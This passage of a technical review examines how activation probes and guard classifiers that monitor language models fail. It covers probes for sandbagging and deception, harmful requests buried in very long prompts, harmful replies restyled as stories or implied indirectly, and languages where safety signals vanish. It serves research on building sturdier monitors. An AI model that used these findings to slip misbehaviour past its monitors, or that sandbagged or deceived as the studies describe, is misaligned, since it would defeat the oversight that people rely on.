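Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves recognise harm, because three of them classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original prompts, not the harmless versions that had misled the probes.

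The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos's probes, which were trained on XSTest, clearly beat a text-only classifier on it, so training on safe and unsafe prompts that share a vocabulary seems to help. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training probes on pairs of prompts that use the same words but differ in intent, and reports a large improvement on such pairs in a pilot study.

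In the same paper, removing the most predictive words from prompts lowered the AUC of ordinary probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far below chance, so the remaining text must have moved the probes' scores toward the wrong class.

### When the text no longer states the behaviour

The text a model reads or writes often reveals its misbehaviour. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, may have a system prompt telling it to do so, or may mention the plan in its reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much probes depend on such text when detecting sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

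The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging result is practically chance. These models were also trained differently, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap.

A probe that flags a stated plan to fail a test is correct if the model carries out the plan. But a text monitor could detect the same plan, and operators use probes partly to catch what the text leaves out. Routine changes to the text could also affect such a probe, since software that shortens a transcript may delete the one sentence the probe relied on.

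Probes can still detect misbehaviour after rewording when other evidence of it remains. In *A False Average*, probes still detected cheating solutions whose reasoning had been reworded, perhaps because the cheating was visible in the solutions themselves.

Probes coped much worse with rewording in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. AUC was at least 0.9997. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back, AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, with 106 items for each kind of rewording.

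Zolfaghari concludes that the probes' direction depends on how a question is phrased. Phrasing can't be the full explanation, because in four of the five models the probes' AUC changed by less than 0.007 on exam questions from a different dataset, which presumably resemble the training questions less than a paraphrase does. The set-up also differs from a real monitor's because the probes compared two fine-tuned models instead of two behaviours of one model. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning leaves a trace that probes detect almost perfectly, whatever the training data contain.

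### Reciting, paraphrasing and translating a lie

A deception probe should flag a model that is trying to mislead someone, but not one that repeats a lie for an honest reason. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) introduced probes for Llama-3.3-70B. On ordinary tests, with a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of these probes on replies that contain falsehoods but deceive nobody, so every flag is a false positive. One probe was trained on simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-played scenarios. In the recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and repeats a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In the paraphrase test, it helps a writer reword a fictional athlete's lie about an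 injured ankle. In the translation test, it translates into Spanish a fictional employee's false claim to be ill.

| What the model does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Recites a deceptive line as an actor | 87–100% |
| Uses sarcasm, plays "wrong answers only", or answers a counterfactual | 87–100% |
| Paraphrases a deceptive line | Below 36% |
| Translates a deceptive line | Below 36% |
| Speaks as a visiting alien | Below 36% |
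| Speaks as a medieval peasant | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception, rather than to an intention to deceive. They limit this conclusion to the probes they tested.

Paraphrase and translation may have removed whatever the probes respond to, so the lower false-positive rates on these tasks do not show that the probes correctly classified them as honest. To find out, a tester would need matching cases in which the model is lying and only the wording or language changes. If the probes missed those lies, the low false-positive rates would be a side effect of the probes being weaker on reworded or translated text.

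The form of the replies may also have affected the probes' scores. In the recital example, the reply consists only of the deceptive line. In the paraphrase example, the model adds an introduction and a closing comment about its rewording, and the translation example also ends with a comment. The probes average their scores over the whole reply, so this honest commentary could pull a score below the threshold.

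The wording of the training prompts also affects how well a probe works. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 deception probes for Gemma-2-9B by putting an "honest" or a "deceptive" instruction before the same facts. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

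Many of the instructions described different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, so this is not purely an effect of wording. Still, two probes built by the same method can score very differently. On one test, in which models deny facts they know, the probe built with the standard instructions had an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. A probe built with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697, although Natarajan and colleagues picked it after seeing the test results.

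### From English to other languages

Two 2026 papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether a probe trained on English works in other languages.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on lies about capital cities that Qwen2.5-1.5B told in English. Like the anchored probes of Bakker and Louizos, it compares each text's activations with those of fixed reference prompts, in this case 48 in English. The probe separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000 in each language.

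The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. The AUC was still 1.000, which rules out length as the explanation. A larger problem is that the lies came from a role-play instruction and the honest answers from a plain question, so a probe that detects role-play in any language would also score 1.000. Nyoma raises the same concern about a related test across subjects.

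Another of Nyoma's experiments suggests that the role-play template contributes to the probes' performance. Probes trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, averaged an AUC of 0.873 within the same family of models. That is still strong, but nobody ran the same check across languages.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts, then wrote a second version of each that sounded natural in their own culture. For three chat models, Oppong and colleagues computed the safety direction r_en in English (the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on safe ones) and a matching vector r_ℓ for each language ℓ. The share of the English signal that a language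 retains is

(r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

A value of 100% means harmful and safe prompts in that language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0% that direction doesn't separate them, and a negative value means harmful prompts lie on the safe side. The table gives the results for literal translations.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
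| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

The formula used earlier for rotated probes can roughly estimate the effect on a monitor. If a probe along the English direction separates the classes by 3 standard deviations in English, its AUC is 0.98. If only 5% of that separation remains in another language and the spread is the same, AUC falls to 0.54. Even with the 27% that remains for Swahili on Llama, AUC would be 0.72, well below the English level.

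Oppong and colleagues also applied ordinary English-trained probes to the translated prompts. The probes often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. The probability was higher for Amharic in some models and for Swahili in Llama. These scores are averages over harmful prompts only, so a probe might score safe Amharic prompts just as high, which would make it useless as a monitor.

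The near-zero percentages may overstate the failure. The safe prompts came from different collections in different languages, including a corpus of translated sentences for Twi, so each r_ℓ mixes harmfulness with differences between collections. The models also handled these languages poorly. Native speakers who read the replies found repetition, sudden switches into other languages and corrupted Amharic script. If a model can't understand a request, its activations may not contain the information a probe needs.

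The two papers differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | English to major languages | English to African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | Russian, Chinese, Spanish, German | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Task | Detecting instructed lies | Detecting harmful requests |
| Models | One, with 1.5 billion parameters | Three, with 7 to 8 billion |
| Contrast | Role-play instruction against plain question | Translated harmful prompts against safe text from other collections |
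| Main measure | AUC | Share of the English direction retained |

Sample sizes don't resolve the question either, because neither paper's text gives the number of prompts used in its cross-language comparison. Nyoma's other experiments used at most 40 facts each, and Oppong and colleagues describe their localised dataset as limited in scale.

Both results could be correct if transfer depends on how well a model has learned a language and how well its safety training works in that language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) gives some support for this. Ivanova tested directions that control refusal in Qwen2.5-14B across languages including Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages where the model's safety training works at least partly also changed refusals in many other languages, but directions from languages where it mostly fails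 did not reliably do so. Ivanova used these directions to change the model's behaviour, whereas a probe only detects it. The study also found that the similarity between two languages' directions does not fully predict whether one works for the other, which is another reason not to treat the percentages above as detection rates.

A developer could reasonably expect a probe to transfer somewhat to languages the model handles well, but would need labelled examples in each language to confirm it. The developer may also need to reset the threshold for each language, using harmless prompts in that language. Oppong and colleagues found that prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic form their own clusters in activation space, away from the English ones. If writing in language ℓ adds roughly the same vector v to every activation, every score in that language shifts by roughly w·v, just as when a model update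 moves all scores together. An English threshold may then flag nearly everything or nearly nothing.

### Short attacks in long texts

Many probes score each token and average the results, which works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a long document. Suppose each token of a 100-token request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a 300-token prompt, the average is +1 and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a 600-token prompt, the average falls to 0. At 100,000 tokens it is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless text.

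Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their cyber-misuse probes for Gemini on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of harmless code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. Their averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and learns which tokens to weight more. It still missed 88% of long attacks, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones even if each harmless token has a small weight.

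Taking a maximum avoids the dilution. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe computes several scores for each token, using separate learned weights known as heads, and adds up the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the text:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ holds the processed activations of token j and vₕ the weights of head h. Harmless tokens elsewhere can't lower this score. They can raise it, however, and a long text gives them many chances. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of a false alarm.

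The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work computes an attention-weighted average over each window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. A short harmful passage can still trigger an alert, but a single odd token is less likely to.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
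| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum over attention windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The plain attention probe therefore still scores fairly well in the last column, although it misses most long attacks. An operator who looked only at the weighted error could easily overlook this failure.

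Adding long texts to the training data also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for such texts don't fit in the processors' memory. The window design was almost as accurate when trained only on short texts.

Monitors that read the text can also miss more attacks when inputs are long. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, to judge the same requests, and it missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

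## Output classifiers when replies are paraphrased or restyled

An output classifier reads only text, so it has to recognise the same harmful reply in many wordings. In the tests so far, when a language model paraphrased replies that a guard model had scored as clearly safe, the guard model almost always still classified them as safe, but it often stopped classifying unsafe replies as unsafe after they were paraphrased. The exact rate is uncertain because the most detailed measurement probably covers only a few dozen unsafe replies and counts changes in verdict in a way that makes them look common.

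### Six guards and their paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested three families of open guard models in two sizes each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model scores a reply's safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. A higher score means a safer reply, the reverse of the probes' scores.

Pinneri and Louizos used one small language model, Qwen1.5-4B, to reply to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and to paraphrase each reply several times. They used the same model to check whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and discarded those that failed. They then sorted the original replies by classifier score and counted how many had at least one paraphrase that scored on the other side of 0.5.

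| Guard | Flipped, original score 0–0.25 (confidently unsafe) | Flipped, 0.25–0.75 (ambiguous) | Flipped, 0.75–1 (confidently safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

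Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, but a flip in the confidently unsafe group means the change in wording at least doubled the score.

Pinneri and Louizos do not state how many replies each group contains, but the percentages suggest rough sizes. The smallest group that could produce a flip rate of 35.71% has 14 replies, 5 of which flipped. For 53.12%, the smallest has 32 replies, 17 of which flipped. For all replies scored below 0.5, the simplest fractions that match the reported flip rates include 13 of 22, 31 of 39 and 47 of 59. Multiples of these counts would also fit, but the unsafe groups probably contained a few dozen replies or fewer. A rate of 0.06%, by contrast, requires at least about 1,500 replies.

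If 5 of 14 is right, the 95% interval for that guard runs from about 16% to 61%, so the observed differences between guards are very weak evidence that the guards really differ.

The uneven groups may also explain part of the uneven result. The guards scored nearly all the replies as safe, so a reply with a very low score may have scored low partly because of unlucky wording, and rewording it would tend to raise the score. A flip from unsafe to safe can correct a mistake. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Both are harmless, so only the second verdict is wrong.

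### Any paraphrase counts

The table counts a reply as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the figure grows with the number of paraphrases. If each of n paraphrases flips independently with probability q, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40%, as with Gao's cases of ten attempts. With twenty paraphrases it rises to 64%, although the guard is the same.

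Flips are not independent across paraphrases of the same reply, because a borderline reply may flip under most wordings and a clear one under none. Suppose every reply has ten paraphrases, and half the replies have at least one that flips the verdict. The share of all paraphrases that flip could then be anywhere from 5%, if each of those replies has only one, to 50%, if all ten flip. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many machine-written paraphrases each reply had, so their rates can't be converted into the chance that one ordinary rewording changes a verdict, or compared directly with studies that count single rewordings.

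### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Paraphrasing errors add up in the same way, and a single bad paraphrase may be enough to flip a whole set.

The filter was the same 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos checked it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the model accepted were equivalent. Accepting only pairs on which the model was at least 95% confident raised this to 83%. Their main text reports a precision of over 90%, but reaching that by this standard requires a confidence cutoff of 98%, which rejects 93% of the equivalent pairs.

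The 64% probably understates the filter's precision on actual paraphrases, because only a quarter of the rated pairs were equivalent and a model asked to paraphrase should produce a higher share. Still, some published examples clearly changed the meaning. When "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", Llama Guard 3 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows some people in and reads like ordinary security advice, so a different verdict is reasonable. In other examples the guard is plainly wrong, as when it scored a demand to seclude people with mental disabilities from society at 0.26 and a version recommending it "for their own protection" at 0.87.

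Better evidence comes from a set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand, without a paraphrasing model. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average safety score of 0.96 across many prompts. After at least one prompt, though, the same reply scored 0.98 lower than a standard refusal. Its score was therefore close to zero, meaning that the guard rated a polite change of subject as almost certainly unsafe.

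### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. The method needs no human labels. It first runs all the paraphrases in a set through the guard, which gives scores p₁ to pₙ, and chooses one target score p̂ for the whole set. It then trains a small LoRA adapter to reduce the average distance from that target,

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

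The difficult step is choosing the target, because an obvious choice, the mean, can contradict most of the guard's verdicts. If a reply's five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, the guard classifies three of them as unsafe, but the mean is 0.51. Training towards that mean would teach the guard to pass all five.

Pinneri and Louizos use the shape of the scores instead. They convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. They then compute a measure of skew from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃,

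(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

When the skew is positive, a few scores lie far above the rest, and the target is the 25th percentile. In the example, the skew is 0.75, so the target is 0.20 and the guard learns to flag all five paraphrases. When a few scores lie far below the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. When the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

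Training towards the average produced some of the lowest flip rates, but it pushed the guards towards passing every reply, which would also make them perfectly consistent. Some guards no longer scored any reply as confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. Training towards the median also lowered accuracy, while the skew-aware target raised it for five of the six guards.

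The skew-aware target still depends entirely on the guard's own scores. If a guard wrongly passes most wordings of a harmful reply, training on this target pushes the guard to pass the other wordings too.

| Guard | Flipped, of replies scored below 0.5 | Flipped, of replies scored 0.5 or above | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
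| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

Pinneri and Louizos summarise the gain as a 58% reduction in variability. They averaged the flip rates of the three score groups with equal weight, so a few dozen unsafe replies count as much as more than a thousand safe ones. Among replies scored safe, which are the great majority, flips became more common in five of the six guards.

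Even the improvement among unsafe replies may partly reflect a change in which replies are counted. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the simplest counts that match the percentages are 31 flips among 39 unsafe replies before training and 32 among 87 after. If these are correct, training more than doubled the number of replies scored unsafe, while the number of flips barely changed. The simplest counts for the two Granite Guardians also show more replies scored unsafe and no fewer flips, going from 29 of 43 to 37 of 79 and from 47 of 59 to 66 of 101. I would want the real counts before calling these guards steadier.

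Accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average (the paper's figure of 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy). This is a real gain for a method without labels, but ShieldGemma still misclassified more than half of the replies.

The effect on calibration also varied by family. Pinneri and Louizos measured the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For the two Llama Guards, this gap fell from 0.28 to 0.19 and from 0.26 to 0.18. For the two Granite Guardians, which were initially well calibrated, it rose from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13.

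Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every log-odds score by a constant, also improved calibration for some guards. It changed no verdicts, because it never moves a score across 0.5, but it does move scores from one group to another. ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3%, presumably because the group filled up with replies that had never flipped. Flip rate by score group is therefore a poor way to compare two guards whose scores are on different scales.

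Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training carried over to new kinds of rewording by having replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell for all six guards. Flips among confidently safe replies rose for three guards, from 6% to 10%, from 13% to 17%, and from 19% to 27%.

Consistency training can also make a guard give the same verdict to sentences that differ in meaning. After training, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.12 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.44, so the guard now classes both as unsafe, even though the second is security advice.

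### Lists, news reports and stories

Even before training, the four odd styles flipped the verdict on between 6% and 49% of confidently safe replies, compared with less than 1% for plain paraphrases. Deployed models rarely use styles such as pirate speech, but they often write lists, reports and stories.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested these more ordinary styles on four safety judges: ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard and HarmBench's classifier. They took 100 replies that people had labelled, half of them harmful. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each reply three times, as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story, with instructions to keep the same information and keywords.

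Someone who couldn't see the original labels then relabelled the rewritten replies. The new labels agreed with the old ones for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news versions. This is a much stronger check than using a small model to test whether two texts mean the same thing.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 50): original | List | News | Story | Harmless replies flagged (of 50): original | Story |
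|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Rewriting replies as lists made almost no difference. Rewriting them as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 0.24, or 12 replies. Llama Guard missed one fewer story and raised three more false alarms. In one example, the story kept the reply's two methods for infiltrating a government agency but added imagery of wolves, shadows and whispers.

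With only 50 harmful replies, some of these differences could be chance. If 12 verdicts changed and wording had no consistent effect, all 12 would go the same way about once in 2,000 tries, so the HarmBench result is hard to dismiss as chance. WildGuard's five extra misses would happen about once in 16 tries. Both calculations assume that no verdict changed in the opposite direction, and any that did would weaken the evidence.

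For three of the judges, stories raised the number of misses and lowered the number of false alarms, as if all the scores had moved towards safe. Under the bell-curve model from the start of the report, ShieldGemma's error rates imply that harmful and harmless replies were 1.28 standard deviations apart in their original form and 1.23 apart as stories. Nearly all of its extra misses would therefore come from a shift in scores, which an operator could correct by setting a separate threshold for stories. For the HarmBench classifier, the separation fell from 1.95 to 1.44, so it also became worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. These estimates are crude because they rest on 50 replies of each kind.

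### When documents surround the reply

A guard's verdict on a reply can also change when the reply stays the same. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question before the model answers. An output classifier usually receives the question along with the reply, so it may also receive the documents, depending on how the operator connects it.

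*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements. The researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 6,795 harmful questions, and eight models wrote about 54,000 replies in total. Five guards then judged each reply twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and passages. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, which received the same kind of safety prompt.

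On average, the passages changed 8.4% of the guards' verdicts on replies and 10.9% of their verdicts on questions. The figures varied widely, and a guard that was steady on questions wasn't necessarily steady on replies. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts on questions, the most of the five, but was the steadiest Llama Guard on replies.

The replies had no labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 changed verdicts by hand, 30 for each guard. In 64% of them, the guard had been right without the passages and wrong with them. The other 36% were corrections, so the 8.4% flip rate implies a net loss of only about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. The same calculation gives a loss of about 7 points for the smaller gpt-oss model, which changed about 15% of its verdicts. Llama Guard 3 probably gained accuracy, since two thirds of its changes were corrections.

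Adding more passages changed few additional verdicts. One passage changed 12.4% of the smaller gpt-oss model's verdicts, and eight changed 15.5%. Replacing relevant passages with random ones lowered the rate of changed verdicts for four of the five guards, but by less than 3 points. The presence of other text seems to matter more than its amount or subject.

Two general remedies helped only slightly. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer cut the share of replies on which its verdict changed by about 1.5 points. Telling the five guards to ignore retrieved passages reduced changed verdicts on replies for each of them, but many remained. An operator who doesn't need the guard to see the passages can leave them out, provided the guard's threshold was also set without them.

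Leaving out context isn't always right, because it should sometimes change the verdict. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. Judges may therefore react to irrelevant context and still fail to adjust for relevant context, and a flip rate measures only the first problem.

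### Newer guards and reworded requests

Most of the 2026 tests reword the user's request instead of the model's reply, so they are only indirect evidence about output classifiers. (*Style Over Substance*, which adds fixed text around replies, is an exception, and *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports changed verdicts even from Llama Guard 4.)

The most reassuring result comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026). It tested 19 guards, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action. Each guard reads the user's request, what the agent has done so far and the proposed action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded 58 requests in six ways, such as adding typos or making them terse, casual or long and polite, while keeping the actions and the correct verdicts the same.

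They also changed only the spacing in each request, to measure how often verdicts change when the wording doesn't. After they subtracted this rate, rewording changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose guard's verdicts. For the four guards built for agents, it changed 1.3%, 1.4%, 1.8% and 3.5%. Rewording almost never reduced recall, but tone affected some small models' false-positive rates. Long, polite requests lowered the rate for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised it for Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0.

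This looks very different from the 36% to 75% that Pinneri and Louizos found, and newer models may account for some of the gap. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the request, which was background information, and left the reply being judged unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when it couldn't see the request, so its perfect stability doesn't show how it would handle a reworded reply.

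How verdict changes are counted matters at least as much. TS-Guard, one of the agent guards, changed about 5.9% of its verdicts under each rewording and 4.5% when only the spacing changed. If a case counted as flipped whenever any of six versions changed the verdict, and those changes were independent, the rates would rise to 30% for rewording and 24% for spacing, so most of the apparent fragility would have nothing to do with wording.

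In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed. Some of the flips in the same model that She et al. attribute to retrieved documents may therefore be random variation, although their study used a different prompt and task.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a much larger effect by varying how openly a request states its aim. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions, with the aim implied, stated plainly or stated bluntly, and had both language models and people check that the intent stayed the same. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions but only 40% of the implied ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 76% and 59%.

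These versions only imply the aim of the request, which gives a guard less evidence. They are therefore not quite paraphrases, and some loss of recall is understandable. But ordinary users often write indirectly, so a test set of blunt requests would overstate how many harmful requests a guard catches in use.

Karne also trained Qwen3Guard on reworded requests, this time with labels, so the guard couldn't succeed by giving everything the same score. Training on harmful requests in all three versions raised recall from 24% to 98% on indirect requests that the protected model had answered. But the guard also learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and flagged 16% of harmless requests written that way. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three versions, false alarms on indirect wording fell to 1.1% and recall was still 89%.

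Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous had the opposite effect. When the guard was trained on these and the original harmful requests, without the reworded versions, recall fell to 4%. Karne attributes this to many of the harmless prompts being indirect themselves, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. As with probes, the training data must include both harmful and harmless examples of each style, so a developer whose guard misses harmful stories would probably need to train it on both harmful and harmless stories.

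Paraphrases can also help set a classifier's threshold. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, assumes that benign paraphrases are exchangeable, meaning that none is more likely than another to get a high score. If a new benign prompt is exchangeable with 19 known ones, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. Flagging only prompts that score higher than all 19 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, whatever the classifier. This guarantee fails if the classifier reacts to style and users write in a style that the 19 examples don't include, because the prompts are then no longer exchangeable.

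## Output classifiers across languages

A guard model may flag a harmful reply in English but pass its Swahili translation because it learned too little Swahili to detect the harm. The translation may also have dropped the harmful content, in which case the model is right to pass it. In other cases, the correct verdict may depend on where people live. For example, advice on brewing beer at home helps with a hobby in Germany but with a crime in a country that bans alcohol.

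Only the lack of Swahili is a fault in the guard. In a count of changed verdicts, all of these cases look alike.

### Splitting a language gap into parts

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate such causes statistically. They studied how often chat models respond safely to harmful requests, but their method would also suit a study of how well guards classify text.

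One study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 prompts of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies.

The analysis uses item response theory, which exam designers use to separate able students from easy questions. The probability of a safe reply is

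P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much this changes for this model in this language |
| β | How hard the prompt is in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt |
| τ | How much harder the language makes this particular prompt |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

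δ, γ and τ are zero in English. If a prompt gets a safe reply 95% of the time in English, a typical τ of 0.46 in another language would lower that rate to 84%, given the average α of 2.72.

The equation alone doesn't determine γ and τ separately, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. The same is true of γ and the average δ, so the data alone can't show whether a language is hard or all the models are weak in it.

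English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family, contrary to the usual assumption that models are safest in English. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompt explained very little of this difference. GPT models fit the usual assumption more often, with their highest rates of unsafe replies in Swahili or Javanese.

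The effect of language also varied by prompt. After allowing for each language's general effect, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the remaining 275 prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Removing τ from the model lowered its AUC for predicting unseen results from 0.940 to 0.888.

### Bad translations and foreign concepts

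A high τ shows that something went wrong with one prompt in one language, but not what went wrong. Automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but some of the most extreme values came from plain mistranslations. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and "drugs" became "medicine" in a question about selling drugs to children. So some of the "unsafe" replies may have been harmless answers to harmless questions.

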